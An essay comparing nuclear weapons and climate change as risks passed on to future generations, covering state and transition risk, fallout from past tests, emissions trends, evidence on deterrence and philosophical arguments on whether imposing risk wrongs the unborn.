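The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a certain condition, and transition risks, which come from moving from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, credits the distinction to his book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. Unless people learn to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The danger of a transition does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so delay may do no harm.

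The EA Forum page associates state risks with natural dangers and transition risks with human-made ones. Nuclear weapons don't fit this pattern, because people made them but the danger lasts as long as states keep them. When Fitch interviewed Ord about *The Precipice*, he raised the point that people should deal with state risks as fast as possible but manage transition risks carefully.

Nuclear disarmament involves both kinds of risk. Keeping the weapons is a state risk, but the last stage of giving them up could also be dangerous. When every country has only a few warheads or none, a government that had secretly kept ten could threaten all the others. Suppose that this stage carried a single 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, and that keeping the weapons carried a risk of 0.25 per cent a year. After about eight years, disarmament would have prevented as much risk as it added. Now suppose that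 better inspections could halve the danger of the last stage but would take ten years to develop. Waiting for them would add about 2.5 percentage points of risk and remove only 1, so disarming at once would be safer. If the yearly risk were 0.05 per cent, waiting would add only 0.5 points and would be the better choice. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who wants to abolish nuclear weapons might still oppose doing it in a hurry.

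Climate change combines transient risks with lasting warming. Emissions warm the planet, and each year at the higher temperature brings some chance of a deadly heatwave or flood. Like nuclear risk, the risk of extreme weather in a given year is transient. If a summer passes without a heatwave, nobody suffers from the one that might have come, but the warming that makes such weather more likely remains.

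Nuclear and climate risk both come from a stock that earlier people built up, of warheads or of carbon dioxide, and that endangers later people every year. The stocks differ in how easily later people can get rid of them. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, because governments decided to dismantle most of them. Whatever governments decided now, they could not within 40 years remove five sixths of the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air.

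Ord compares humanity's situation to walking along a narrow ledge above a drop. He does not think people can simply step back, but he expects the dangerous stretch to end if they get through it. On this view, nuclear weapons are a state risk within a longer transition to a safer world. The total risk still depends on how many years the danger lasts and whether it ends at all.

### Who would be responsible for a war in 2100?

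Responsibility for warming is fairly easy to divide, at least in principle. Together, the people who emit in 2026 will cause about 0.02°C of the warming in 2100, and later actions will hardly change that unless they remove the carbon.

A nuclear war in 2100 could happen only if people had built nuclear weapons and no later generation had abolished them for good. The people who built the first bombs made a discovery that nobody could take back, and they could foresee that rivals would follow. But by 2100 they will have been dead for decades, and their successors will have had a century and a half to disarm.

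People alive today fall between the builders and those who would fight a nuclear war in 2100. If the risk they run passes without disaster, that risk will have contributed nothing to the later war. But they will have contributed to it by handing on a working arsenal, with new missiles and submarines designed to last for decades. If they had abolished nuclear weapons, the war would probably not have happened.

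One group's blame for nuclear risk does not necessarily reduce another's. If several people can each stop a fire and none of them does, each may be fully to blame for the damage. Those who keep nuclear weapons seem to bear more responsibility than those who first built them, because they have known about the danger for longer and have had more chances to end it. How much they bear depends on whether they could realistically disarm, and on whether they make disarmament easier or harder for later generations.

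Rendall thinks nuclear disarmament is possible, since an international government with enough power could enforce it. States value other things more, including their sovereignty, so they do not pursue disarmament. That is a serious charge against the great powers as a group, but a weaker one against a single government, which cannot create such an authority alone.

People often blame other countries for nuclear risk. Rendall cites a 1987 survey in which Britons thought that their country was not responsible for the risk of nuclear war and could do nothing to remove it. Since at least the late 1990s, Russians have seen the United States as the main source of the danger. Some of this may be accurate, but if people in every nuclear state blame other countries, each generation can pass the problem on without feeling responsible.

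### Fallout and contaminated land

Nuclear weapons have already caused lasting harm without a war between nuclear powers. In 1961 and 1962, during the crises over Berlin and Cuba, the United States and the Soviet Union tested bombs with a combined yield of 264 megatons, about 60 per cent of the total yield of all atmospheric tests. The risk of war in those two years has passed, but the radioactive carbon from the tests will last for thousands of years.

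The neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn some of the nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which takes about 5,700 years to lose half its radioactivity. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet Union's hydrogen bombs, worried that the carbon-14 would harm people even if the world avoided nuclear war. In 1958 he estimated that the tests carried out by then would eventually cause serious illness in about 330,000 people.

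Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, repeated the calculation with modern figures. A United Nations committee had estimated that carbon-14 from the tests would eventually give people a total dose of 26 million person-sieverts (the average dose multiplied by the number of people), 90 per cent of it after 2050. The US National Academies put the risk of cancer at 5 to 20 per cent per sievert, so von Hippel estimated 1.3 to 5.2 million cases. Sakharov's method gives about 3 million when applied to all the atmospheric tests. He assumed a much larger future population than the committee did, but a lower risk per sievert.

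The dose to any one person is tiny. If the population stays at 10 billion, the total over thousands of years is 2.6 millisieverts for each place in that population, shared among the generations who fill it. A person receives about that much from natural sources in a single year. The estimate of millions of cases assumes that risk is proportional to dose, even at the smallest doses. If very small doses do no harm, most of those cases will not occur. Counting cancers cannot settle the question, because the extra cases will be too few to detect among all the others. Better treatment could also reduce the deaths. Burning fossil fuels has slightly weakened the effect, because it adds ordinary carbon to the air and dilutes the radioactive carbon.

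Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* gives at least two million extra cancer deaths from the atmospheric tests, and a similar number of deaths from heart attacks and strokes. The doses and risks von Hippel uses imply roughly 0.75 to 3 million cancer deaths from all the fallout, if half the cancers are fatal. Two million is therefore plausible, but "at least" is too confident.

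The harm near the test sites is much easier to see. *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen and Østern, 2025) counts 2,069 nuclear tests between 1945 and 2017, nearly all of them in places that now belong to fifteen states. The United States carried out 67 in the Marshall Islands. *Legacy of US nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025) reports that the fallout reached the whole country, but the American government recognises only three atolls for cancer screening. On the atolls it classes as low-exposure, the average thyroid dose was 60 per cent higher than among the people evacuated from Pripyat after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

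Chatham House's *The long ‘fight for justice’ of Britain’s nuclear test veterans* (2025) reports that some land used for nuclear tests will stay uninhabitable for thousands of years. In Algeria, the authorities still do not know exactly where France buried radioactive waste, including plutonium, so later generations inherit the danger without the information they need to avoid it.

Making the weapons has also contaminated land, a harm that Casey-Maslen and Østern's study leaves out. History News Network's *The Shockingly High Number of Casualties of America's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2016) describes uranium mines that companies abandoned, often as open pits, polluting the air, land and water of nearby communities. The Hanford site in Washington state, which made plutonium for American bombs until the 1980s, still stores around 200 million litres of radioactive and chemical waste in underground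 tanks.

Past nuclear tests, like past emissions, harm later people whether or not a nuclear war ever happens. Responsibility is easier to assign than it would be for a war in 2100, because investigators can trace the damage to particular explosions, and most of the governments that ordered them still exist. Norwegian People's Aid holds the nuclear-armed states primarily responsible, but notes that no international body has the task of helping the affected countries.

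The danger of nuclear war is therefore transient, but some of what states do to keep the weapons, such as testing them, can cause lasting contamination. This contamination matters more for what states owe for past tests than for decisions made now. China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980, so keeping the weapons for another year adds far less contamination than a year in the early 1960s did. Testing could start again, however. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapon tests to resume. His energy secretary later said that these would involve no nuclear explosions, but President Putin told his ministries to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests.

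### Near misses with tipping points

*Confronting risks* (Vanderheiden 2011) compares climate change with nuclear power stations. The risk from climate change rises steadily with the concentration of greenhouse gases, whereas a nuclear disaster either happens or does not. The same contrast applies to nuclear weapons. Climate tipping points share features of both kinds of risk, because an ice sheet either passes its threshold or does not, but accumulated warming determines how close it is.

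A decade in which no threshold is crossed differs from a decade without nuclear war because its warming remains and can make further emissions riskier. In the earlier example, the ice sheet's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2°C of warming. A first decade of emissions that warms the world from 1 to 1.19°C has a 19 per cent chance of crossing it. If the ice sheet survives, the threshold must lie between 1.19 and 2°C, so another decade of the same emissions has a 23 per cent chance of crossing it. If the ice sheet survives that too, the chance is 31 per cent in the third decade and, if it survives again, 44 per cent in the fourth.

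If the yearly risk of nuclear war is constant, a decade without war leaves the risk for the next decade unchanged. The danger from the ice sheet rises even after a decade that ends safely, because that decade's emissions have used up part of the safety margin.

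## Whether either danger will shrink without new decisions

If emissions and the yearly risk of nuclear war both fell towards zero without new decisions, people born in 2126 would have less to fear from either. Emissions have almost stopped growing, largely because clean energy has become cheap, but nothing comparable is reducing the risk of nuclear war.

### Emissions have nearly stopped growing

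Carbon dioxide emissions grew by an average of 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before, but they have not begun to fall. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall slightly in 2026, but total emissions, which include those from deforestation, to rise from 42.8 billion tonnes to a record 43.3 billion.

Unusual events explain much of both changes. The conflict in Iran and the closure of the strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil tankers, cut emissions from oil by 1.9 per cent. Peat fires in south-east Asia, in a year of strong El Niño weather, pushed up emissions from land. Even the dip is uncertain, as Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5 per cent fall in fossil emissions to a 0.6 per cent rise.

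The slowdown over the whole decade has a more lasting cause, which is that new solar and wind farms now usually produce electricity more cheaply than new coal or gas plants. Storage and power lines add to the cost of relying on them. Together with electric vehicles, solar and wind offset about two thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. Fossil fuels still meet part of the growth, so emissions will fall steadily only when clean energy grows faster than demand.

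The world total is nearly flat because emissions are falling in some countries and rising in others. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints part of the summary of the latest annual emissions review by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly greenhouse gas emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions in 2026 to fall by about 1 per cent in China and 1.5 per cent in the European Union, but to rise by 4.4 per cent in India.

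UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries also carry out their pledges, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports. The current-policy figure fell from 3.1°C in the 2024 review to 2.8°C in the 2025 one, partly because the method changed, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025). It did not fall again in 2026. The pledges would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the lowest-warming path that UNEP still considers possible requires a 45 per cent cut, and warming would still peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

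### Why falling emissions still add warming

If carbon dioxide emissions fall from their 2026 level by the same percentage every year, total emissions from then on equal the first year's emissions divided by the yearly rate of decline. Garwin used the same calculation for a shrinking risk of war. Multiplying total emissions by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives the extra warming.

| Yearly fall in emissions | Total still to come (billion tonnes) | Extra warming |
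|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,330 | 1.9°C |
| 2% | 2,165 | 1.0°C |
| 5.7% | 760 | 0.3°C |
| 10% | 433 | 0.2°C |

UNEP's lowest path requires greenhouse gas emissions to fall by about 5.7 per cent a year until 2035. A decline as slow as this year's dip in fossil emissions would make little difference to warming. If total carbon dioxide emissions fell by 0.4 per cent every year for a century, they would add 1.6°C, compared with 1.9°C if they did not fall at all.

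Each delay therefore raises the temperature at which warming stops. On UNEP's lowest path, carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around 2050, and the temperature peaks at about the same time. Bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century, more than seven years of emissions at the present rate. UNEP considers it uncertain whether that much can be removed.

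### Smaller arsenals, but no plan to give them up

The long decline in the number of nuclear warheads has nearly stopped. SIPRI's count of 12,187 includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling, so the total can drop while states add new weapons. Crilley's *Framing the Bomb* (2025) reports that every nuclear state is modernising or enlarging its arsenal. In *Is there a nuclear world order?* (2026), the French nuclear-policy specialist Hautecouverture expects China's arsenal to grow, though he finds it hard to determine by how much. He adds that arsenals overall are not growing sharply and remain far below their level at the end of the Cold War.

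The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on up to 700 deployed launchers. Russia had announced in 2023 that it would suspend its participation. The two governments had already used the only extension the treaty allowed, so lasting legal limits now require a new agreement.

The number of warheads affects how much damage a war could do more than it affects the chance that one starts. The Cuban missile crisis made 1962 probably the most dangerous year of the Cold War, though the world had less than half as many warheads then as in 1986. The chance of war depends more on relations between states, on warning systems and on leaders' judgement, none of which reliably improves with time.

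Hautecouverture writes that the officials who run nuclear deterrence never thought the collapse of the Soviet Union had made it obsolete, and that they intend it to be permanent. Other states may want their own weapons because people in Europe, South Korea and Japan increasingly doubt that the United States would defend them. Nine nuclear states make 36 possible pairs of opponents, and twelve would make 66. Few of these pairs are enemies, but each new nuclear state could bring an existing rivalry with it.

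In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord compared how the two dangers had changed since he finished his book about five years earlier. He judged that existential risk, the chance that a disaster ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential, had fallen for climate change and risen for nuclear weapons.

Ord gave two reasons for the change in climate risk. Emissions were heading for a path between the lower two of the four standard scenarios. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles, from a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C to 2.5 to 4°C. People's efforts to cut emissions had made the future safer, whereas the narrower range only showed that extreme warming had always been less likely than scientists had feared.

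Ord thought nuclear arsenals were more likely to grow than to shrink. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the MacArthur Foundation had stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, for which it had provided about 45 per cent of the money.

Newer figures mostly support his view. Projected warming of 2.8°C is far below the worst scenarios, and SIPRI expects the number of warheads to rise, though it has not yet done so. But Ord was asking about extreme outcomes, and a lower chance of 5°C does not help a coastal town that floods at 2.8°C. The narrower range also makes very mild warming less likely, which is bad for later generations.

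Warming might raise the yearly risk of nuclear war by worsening disputes between nuclear-armed neighbours over water, food or migration. India and Pakistan both depend on the Indus river, and India suspended their water-sharing treaty shortly before the fighting of May 2025, though a terrorist attack, not a drought, set off that crisis. Evidence for a general effect is limited. *Existential silos* (2025), a review of policy documents and scholarship from 1990 to 2024, found that work on the two dangers had neglected how they might interact. If warming raised the yearly risk from 0.25 to 0.3 per cent, the cumulative risk over a century would rise from 22 to 26 per cent. Part of each year's nuclear risk would then be a lasting effect of past emissions.

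### Do nuclear weapons prevent war?

Governments that keep nuclear weapons usually argue that the weapons prevent major wars. The best-known evidence is that the great powers have not fought an all-out war against each other since 1945. Rendall notes that such wars averaged about two per century in the modern era. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years is about 20 per cent, so the long peace is modest evidence for deterrence.

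Suppose that nuclear weapons cut the yearly chance of a great-power war from 2 to 0.5 per cent. The chance of eighty years of peace would then be 67 per cent. Someone who in 1945 thought the weapons were as likely to have this effect as to have none should now be about 77 per cent confident that they have it. That figure would be lower if the calculation included other explanations for the peace, such as trade, alliances, the spread of democracy and the memory of two world wars.

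*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, compared pairs of states that have nuclear weapons with pairs that do not. It found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to go to war with each other. There have been few such pairs, and wars are rare, so this result does not rule out a large effect.

Individual crises are hard to interpret too. Governments say their arsenals deter enemies, but Perkovich writes in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) that it is very difficult to measure when they do. In 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert to make Soviet leaders press North Vietnam for concessions, but neither Moscow nor Hanoi seemed to react. Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December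 2024. Perkovich thinks most were only frightening reminders of Russia's strength. The exception came in autumn 2022, when evidence indicated that Russian commanders might be preparing to use smaller nuclear weapons.

The war in Ukraine partly fits the case for deterrence. NATO countries have armed Ukraine but have not sent their armies to fight Russia, and Russia has not invaded the countries that supply the weapons. But nuclear weapons did not prevent the invasion, and may have made it easier by discouraging others from intervening. When both sides fear a large war, one may feel free to start a small one, expecting that the other will not escalate. Specialists call this the stability-instability paradox. Small wars can grow, so nuclear weapons could make major war rarer while creating more occasions for a nuclear war to start.

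Specialists still disagree about the overall effect of nuclear weapons. In a 2025 issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review, Ayesha Zafar credits deterrence with helping to keep the war in Ukraine from turning nuclear, whereas Tom Sauer argues that nuclear weapons make conflict and nuclear proliferation more likely. This uncertainty favours keeping the weapons, because a leader who believes in deterrence can cite every peaceful year as a success, and only a war would clearly prove the belief wrong.

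### Benefits now, costs later

Deterrence may work for the people who rely on it and still harm their descendants, if Rendall is right that it is a front-loaded good, as fossil fuels are. Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, calls the power of the living over later generations the tyranny of the contemporary.

Economists often describe pollution as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by polluting, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none polluted. Countries in this position have a reason to make a deal and can punish anyone who breaks it. Generations that do not overlap cannot make or enforce a deal with each other. For example, people in 2150 cannot pay people in 2026 to burn less coal, or retaliate if they refuse. People in 2026 also gain nothing from restraint in 2150, so Gardiner considers the problem between generations harder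 to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

He also criticises economic models that assume countries gain nothing if they all pollute. People alive today may gain a good deal, because they get cheap energy and avoid most of the damage. If governments represent only these people, an agreement that does little about emissions may suit every government that signs it.

Leaving emissions cuts to later generations makes climate change harder to limit. If countries had started in 2019, cutting emissions by 5 per cent a year would have kept warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit. They now need cuts of 5.7 per cent a year, and even these would let warming exceed the limit by 0.2 to 0.3°C. *Five Facts You Need To Know* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report, as saying "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions".

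People who live under nuclear deterrence enjoy higher status and, if it works, a lower risk of conventional war. Rendall argues that each generation in the nuclear states may gain on balance until one of them suffers a nuclear war.

An example with invented numbers illustrates when his argument works. Suppose that deterrence lowers each generation's chance of a conventional great-power war by 20 percentage points, and that such a war would do 1 unit of harm. Deterrence then spares each generation 0.2 units of expected harm. Suppose also that a nuclear war would do 20 units of harm to people alive at the time and 80 to everyone born later.

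| Chance of nuclear war in a generation | Benefit to the living | Expected harm to the living | Expected harm to later people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 6% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

If the risk is 0.1 per cent, deterrence is worth it even counting the harm to later people. At 0.5 per cent, the living gain, but the expected harm to later people outweighs that gain, as Rendall describes. At 6 per cent, the living lose too, so selfishness cannot explain why they keep the weapons.

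The median expert estimate of 0.25 per cent a year is about 6 per cent over 25 years. On these numbers, deterrence would be a bad bet for everyone. However, that estimate counts any nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people, and most such wars might do far less harm than the one in the example. Rendall's argument applies only if the risk is low enough for the living to accept but too high for their descendants. He claims only that each generation "may" gain.

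### Substitutes for oil and for the bomb

Stärk expects the appeal of fossil fuels to fade and the perceived benefits of nuclear deterrence to last. One reason to agree is that fossil fuels have a substitute. A solar farm produces the same electricity as a coal plant, and the country that builds it benefits whatever its neighbours do. But a state that gives up nuclear weapons while its rival keeps them may be less safe. Cheap technology can therefore cut emissions without an international agreement, but it has not yet given states another way to deter a nuclear-armed enemy.

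Rendall draws a similar lesson from three decades of climate negotiations. Rich states have made only limited sacrifices for other countries or later generations, so he thinks cheap clean energy is more likely than moral argument to solve the climate problem. He expects that any solution to the problem of nuclear weapons will also come from technological or political innovation.

People may keep defending fossil fuels for a long time, even as the fuels become less attractive. Cutting emissions costs fossil fuel producers far more than anyone else, so they lobby hard against it, according to *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, published by the British Academy. The second Trump administration turned the United States away from its predecessor's clean energy policies (Colgan and Genovese 2025, *Global Climate Politics after the Return of President Trump*).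 American fossil emissions are still on course to fall by 1.3 per cent in 2026, mainly because power companies are burning less coal after a spike in 2025. Fossil fuels are harder to replace in steel, cement and fertiliser production and long-distance flights than in electricity generation, so cheap solar power could make emissions fall without bringing them to zero.

Nuclear weapons might become obsolete too. Rendall allows that unforeseen developments could make them harmless or irrelevant. The most obvious such development is a defence that could stop nearly all incoming missiles, but building one might be dangerous. Fear of retaliation discourages each side from striking first. A state that expected to block retaliation would have less to fear from attacking, and its rival might feel pressure to attack before the defence was ready. Hautecouverture therefore lists the absence of defences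 against a massive attack among the classic conditions for stability between nuclear powers.

Better relations between states could also make the weapons irrelevant. War within Western Europe now seems unthinkable, and Rendall sees no law of nature that would stop such a peace from spreading. But he warns that peace arrangements can break down. The Concert of Europe, a system of cooperation among the great powers after the Napoleonic wars, lasted about forty years before the Crimean War.

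Waiting for nuclear weapons to become obsolete is reasonable only if the yearly risk of nuclear war is very low. If obsolescence takes two centuries, the chance of a nuclear war in that time is about 10 per cent at a yearly risk of 0.05 per cent, and 39 per cent at 0.25 per cent.

Recent wars have probably made nuclear weapons more attractive. Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, has lost land to a nuclear-armed neighbour. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, and a further military campaign followed in 2026. Hautecouverture thinks the attacks show that a state that comes close to building a bomb now risks a brutal military response. Some governments may decide not to try, while others may conclude that Iran would have been safer if it had already built one. He considers the effect on the spread of nuclear weapons an open question.

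Stärk's contrast therefore holds as a prediction about the direction of each danger. A cheaper product is replacing fossil fuels, though too slowly to end warming soon, while nuclear weapons show no sign yet of losing their appeal.

### Why the danger invites delay

Stärk writes that the nuclear threat "appears manageable at each point in time". If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.25 per cent, a leader with a four-year term faces about a 1 per cent chance of war while in office. A leader who ignores the danger will very probably leave office before any war happens. If another leader halved the risk, nobody would notice, because either way there would probably be no war. Rendall argues that officials therefore get little credit for making nuclear war less likely, and turn to problems where results come sooner.

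But voters do not seem to think the nuclear risk is low. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent. In a 1980s study at the University of New Hampshire, 44 per cent of students thought nuclear war before 2000 was at least as likely as not, and 88 per cent did not expect, or want, to survive one. Over half of the students were involved in social or political causes, but only 12 per cent were involved in anything directly related to the nuclear arms race.

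Rendall's explanation is that people expect nuclear war at some point, but not soon. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a distant worry, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. In mid-2022, months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans again named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a wide margin.

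Surveys may also exaggerate how much people worry, because their questions bring the danger to mind. In one European study, 80 per cent agreed at least partly that the prospect of nuclear war frightened them, yet 39 per cent agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about it.

Greater fear would not necessarily lead to disarmament. Rendall cites research in which Americans who saw a greater threat of nuclear attack more strongly favoured keeping nuclear weapons. Surveys show that Americans and Russians would like all countries to disarm but doubt that it can happen. People may take a problem less seriously if they see no easy solution. Campaigns that only describe the horrors of nuclear war could therefore increase support for the weapons.

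Stärk makes a narrower claim, that people are becoming less aware of what nuclear weapons could do to later generations. The editors of the Intergenerational Justice Review likewise ask why so many people now see climate change as the defining existential risk while nuclear risk is "largely forgotten". Fear of nuclear war does return in a crisis. Perkovich writes that in the autumn of 2022 it was more prominent than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. But this fear is about the next few weeks rather than the next few centuries, and it fades when the crisis passes.

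Personal memory of the atomic bombings is fading too, since most people alive today were born after Hiroshima. In 2019, about a quarter of young Russians could not name any occasion when anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Heatwaves and floods, by contrast, regularly remind people that the climate is changing, but these reminders do not guarantee action. The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied a Norwegian town whose residents knew that warming threatened their way of life and were active in other causes. Most still did almost nothing about warming, largely because they felt powerless.

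A long period without disaster can make a danger seem smaller than it is. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, NASA officials had seen many flights succeed despite small design flaws, and they worried less about the flaws after each success.

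## Whether exposing future people to a risk wrongs them

A century without nuclear war would not show that the people who kept the weapons had treated their descendants fairly, just as a shuttle's safe landing did not show that NASA had been right to launch it. Stärk holds that nuclear deterrence wrongs future generations by imposing potential harm on them. If she is right, people born in 2126 could have a complaint even if no nuclear war ever happens.

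The argument can run as follows:

1. Keeping nuclear weapons exposes people not yet born to a risk of grave harm.
2. These people have not consented to the risk, and they gain less from the weapons than the people who keep them.
3. Exposing others to a grave risk, without their consent and mostly for one's own benefit, wrongs them even if the harm never happens.
4. Keeping nuclear weapons therefore wrongs future people, even if no war comes.

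Nuclear weapons expose future people to risk. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.25 per cent, a child born in 2126 has a 22 per cent chance of being born after one. The editors of the Intergenerational Justice Review point out that these people have not consented. But the unborn cannot consent to any policy, so their lack of consent cannot by itself make a policy wrong. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Derek Parfit describes a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient from blindness but leaves a scar on her face. The surgeon acts without her consent but does nothing wrong, because the patient gains far more than she loses. Whether nuclear weapons wrong future people therefore depends on who gains and who loses from them.

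The most disputed step is the claim that a risk can wrong people whom it never harms.

### The driver who hits nobody

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines that Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Rowe thinks Beth plausibly wrongs Adam, and treats whether she also harms him as a separate question.

The philosopher Rahul Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, uses a similar case. A car speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. "Nothing bad happened, but something could have", he writes, and he thinks this is enough for the driver to have wronged them. He argues that an earlier generation likewise wrongs future people if it endangers them for a small gain, even if no disaster follows.

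But sober drivers also put pedestrians at risk, and few people think these drivers wrong everyone they pass. If imposing any risk at all were wrong, hardly any ordinary activity would be acceptable. Beth's driving was wrong because she had no good reason for it when she could have taken a taxi. Careful driving is easier to justify because pedestrians also benefit from deliveries and ambulances, and many of them drive too.

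Future people cannot put the present generation at risk in return, which makes the nuclear case look worse than careful driving. But governments that keep nuclear weapons believe they are preventing a major war, which is a far better reason for imposing a risk than Beth's. The drunk driver example shows that someone can wrong a person without harming them. Whether nuclear deterrence wrongs future people in this way depends on how much good it does.

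Adam was also alive when Beth drove past, but people born in 2126 are not alive during the dangers of 2026. Karnein (2015), in *Climate Change and Justice between Nonoverlapping Generations*, discusses a bomb under a kindergarten, set to explode in six years. It would kill five-year-olds who do not yet exist and a caretaker who is now 18. It would be strange to say the bomber violates only the caretaker's rights. Karnein argues that even if the bomb fails to go off, the bomber has wronged everyone who might have been in the building.

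### Is a risk itself a harm?

Some philosophers explain Beth's wrong by saying that the risk itself harmed Adam. Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that people prefer not to be in danger, so putting them in danger makes their lives go worse, even if they escape injury. John Oberdiek argues that the harm is to autonomy, because imposing a risk takes away safe options, much as a hidden trap makes a path unsafe even for someone who never steps on it.

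Bowen (2022), however, argues in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* that risk is a harm in few cases or none. In his example, a man plays one round of Russian roulette on his sleeping housemate and never does it again. The gun does not fire. On the usual account, something harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and this woman wakes up no worse off. If she finds out, she may be frightened and buy a lock, but those harms come from learning about the risk. On Bowen's view, what the housemate did must therefore matter for some other reason.

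Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, raises a related doubt about risks that regulators measure as frequencies within a group. The same passenger might have a 50 per cent chance of dying when grouped with people on a faulty aeroplane and a far lower chance when grouped with people flying on a Thursday, so it is unclear which figure would measure the harm. Adler argues that regulators should stop relying on risk in this sense, and that if the law punishes only harm, it should not punish people merely for imposing such risks.

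The idea that risk is itself a harm is especially hard to apply to people born after the danger has passed, because in 2026 they have no preferences to frustrate and no options to lose. The idea fits children alive now better, because they have to live under the threat. If nuclear weapons still exist in 2126, it would also fit the people alive then, though they would be facing the danger of their own time rather than today's.

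### A wrong without a harm

Kumar explains how imposing a risk can wrong people without treating the risk itself as a harm. He relies on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, in which the test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule that permits the act. This means comparing the strongest objection to the rule with the strongest objections to the alternatives. People must make this comparison before they know the outcome, so they weigh each possible harm by its probability. The outcome doesn't affect whether the act wronged anyone, though it may affect what compensation they are owed.

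Kumar considers cases in which people alive today gain only slightly better lives while later people risk early death, and he concludes that the later people have the stronger objection. The comparison is closer for nuclear weapons, because people alive today could object that disarmament might expose them to a war that kills tens of millions. The strength of their objection depends on how much deterrence reduces the chance of such a war, which specialists dispute.

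Other philosophers reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that people have a right not to be exposed by others to risks of relevant harm, and tries to balance it against the rights of those who impose the risks. Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, reasons that future people's tastes and technology are unpredictable, but that they will need food and water. He therefore suggests that, without a good enough justification, it is wrong to impose a risk on them if the risk threatens their ability to meet such basic needs and is supported by a scientifically based scenario.

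A large nuclear war fits Ekeli's conditions well, since climate and crop models predict it would cause mass starvation. A limited war fits less clearly, because scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Severe climate change could also fit. However, neither condition sets a minimum probability, so they leave open how small a risk would be acceptable.

### The view that only outcomes count

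Many people think that judgements about risk are only a substitute for judgements about harm. According to a review of Oberdiek's work on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review recent work, this view is not confined to utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on welfare. On this view, a drunk driver who gets home safely has wronged nobody, but it was still a mistake to let her drive, because drunk drivers often kill people. Oberdiek replies that it makes sense to say such a driver did something wrong, though he accepts that good reasons can justify many risks.

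The outcome view implies that people born in 2126 after a century without nuclear war have no complaint. But keeping nuclear weapons in 2026 could still be wrong if the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. The choice between the three views therefore affects who could complain if luck prevents a war more than it affects what governments should do now.

Kumar thinks that whether a risk wrongs future people also affects how seriously people take their duties to the future. People usually put obligations to particular people ahead of a general aim of making the world better. If they have obligations to one another but only a general aim of helping future people, present needs will seem to come first. Governments could then more easily reject emissions cuts to protect today's jobs.

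Kumar says that if nobody turns out to live in the further future, choosing the risky policy was still wrong but wronged no one in that future. A nuclear war that ended humanity would therefore leave no later people with a complaint. This result is awkward because Schell and McMahan thought the loss of all later generations was the worst thing about such a war.

### Climate victims have a simpler complaint

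People born in 2126 will almost certainly inherit a hotter planet, so their complaint does not depend on whether risk alone can wrong someone. They are more like a pedestrian hit by a car than one narrowly missed. On Kumar's account, they may also be owed compensation, whereas people who narrowly escaped a nuclear war may have been wronged without being owed any.

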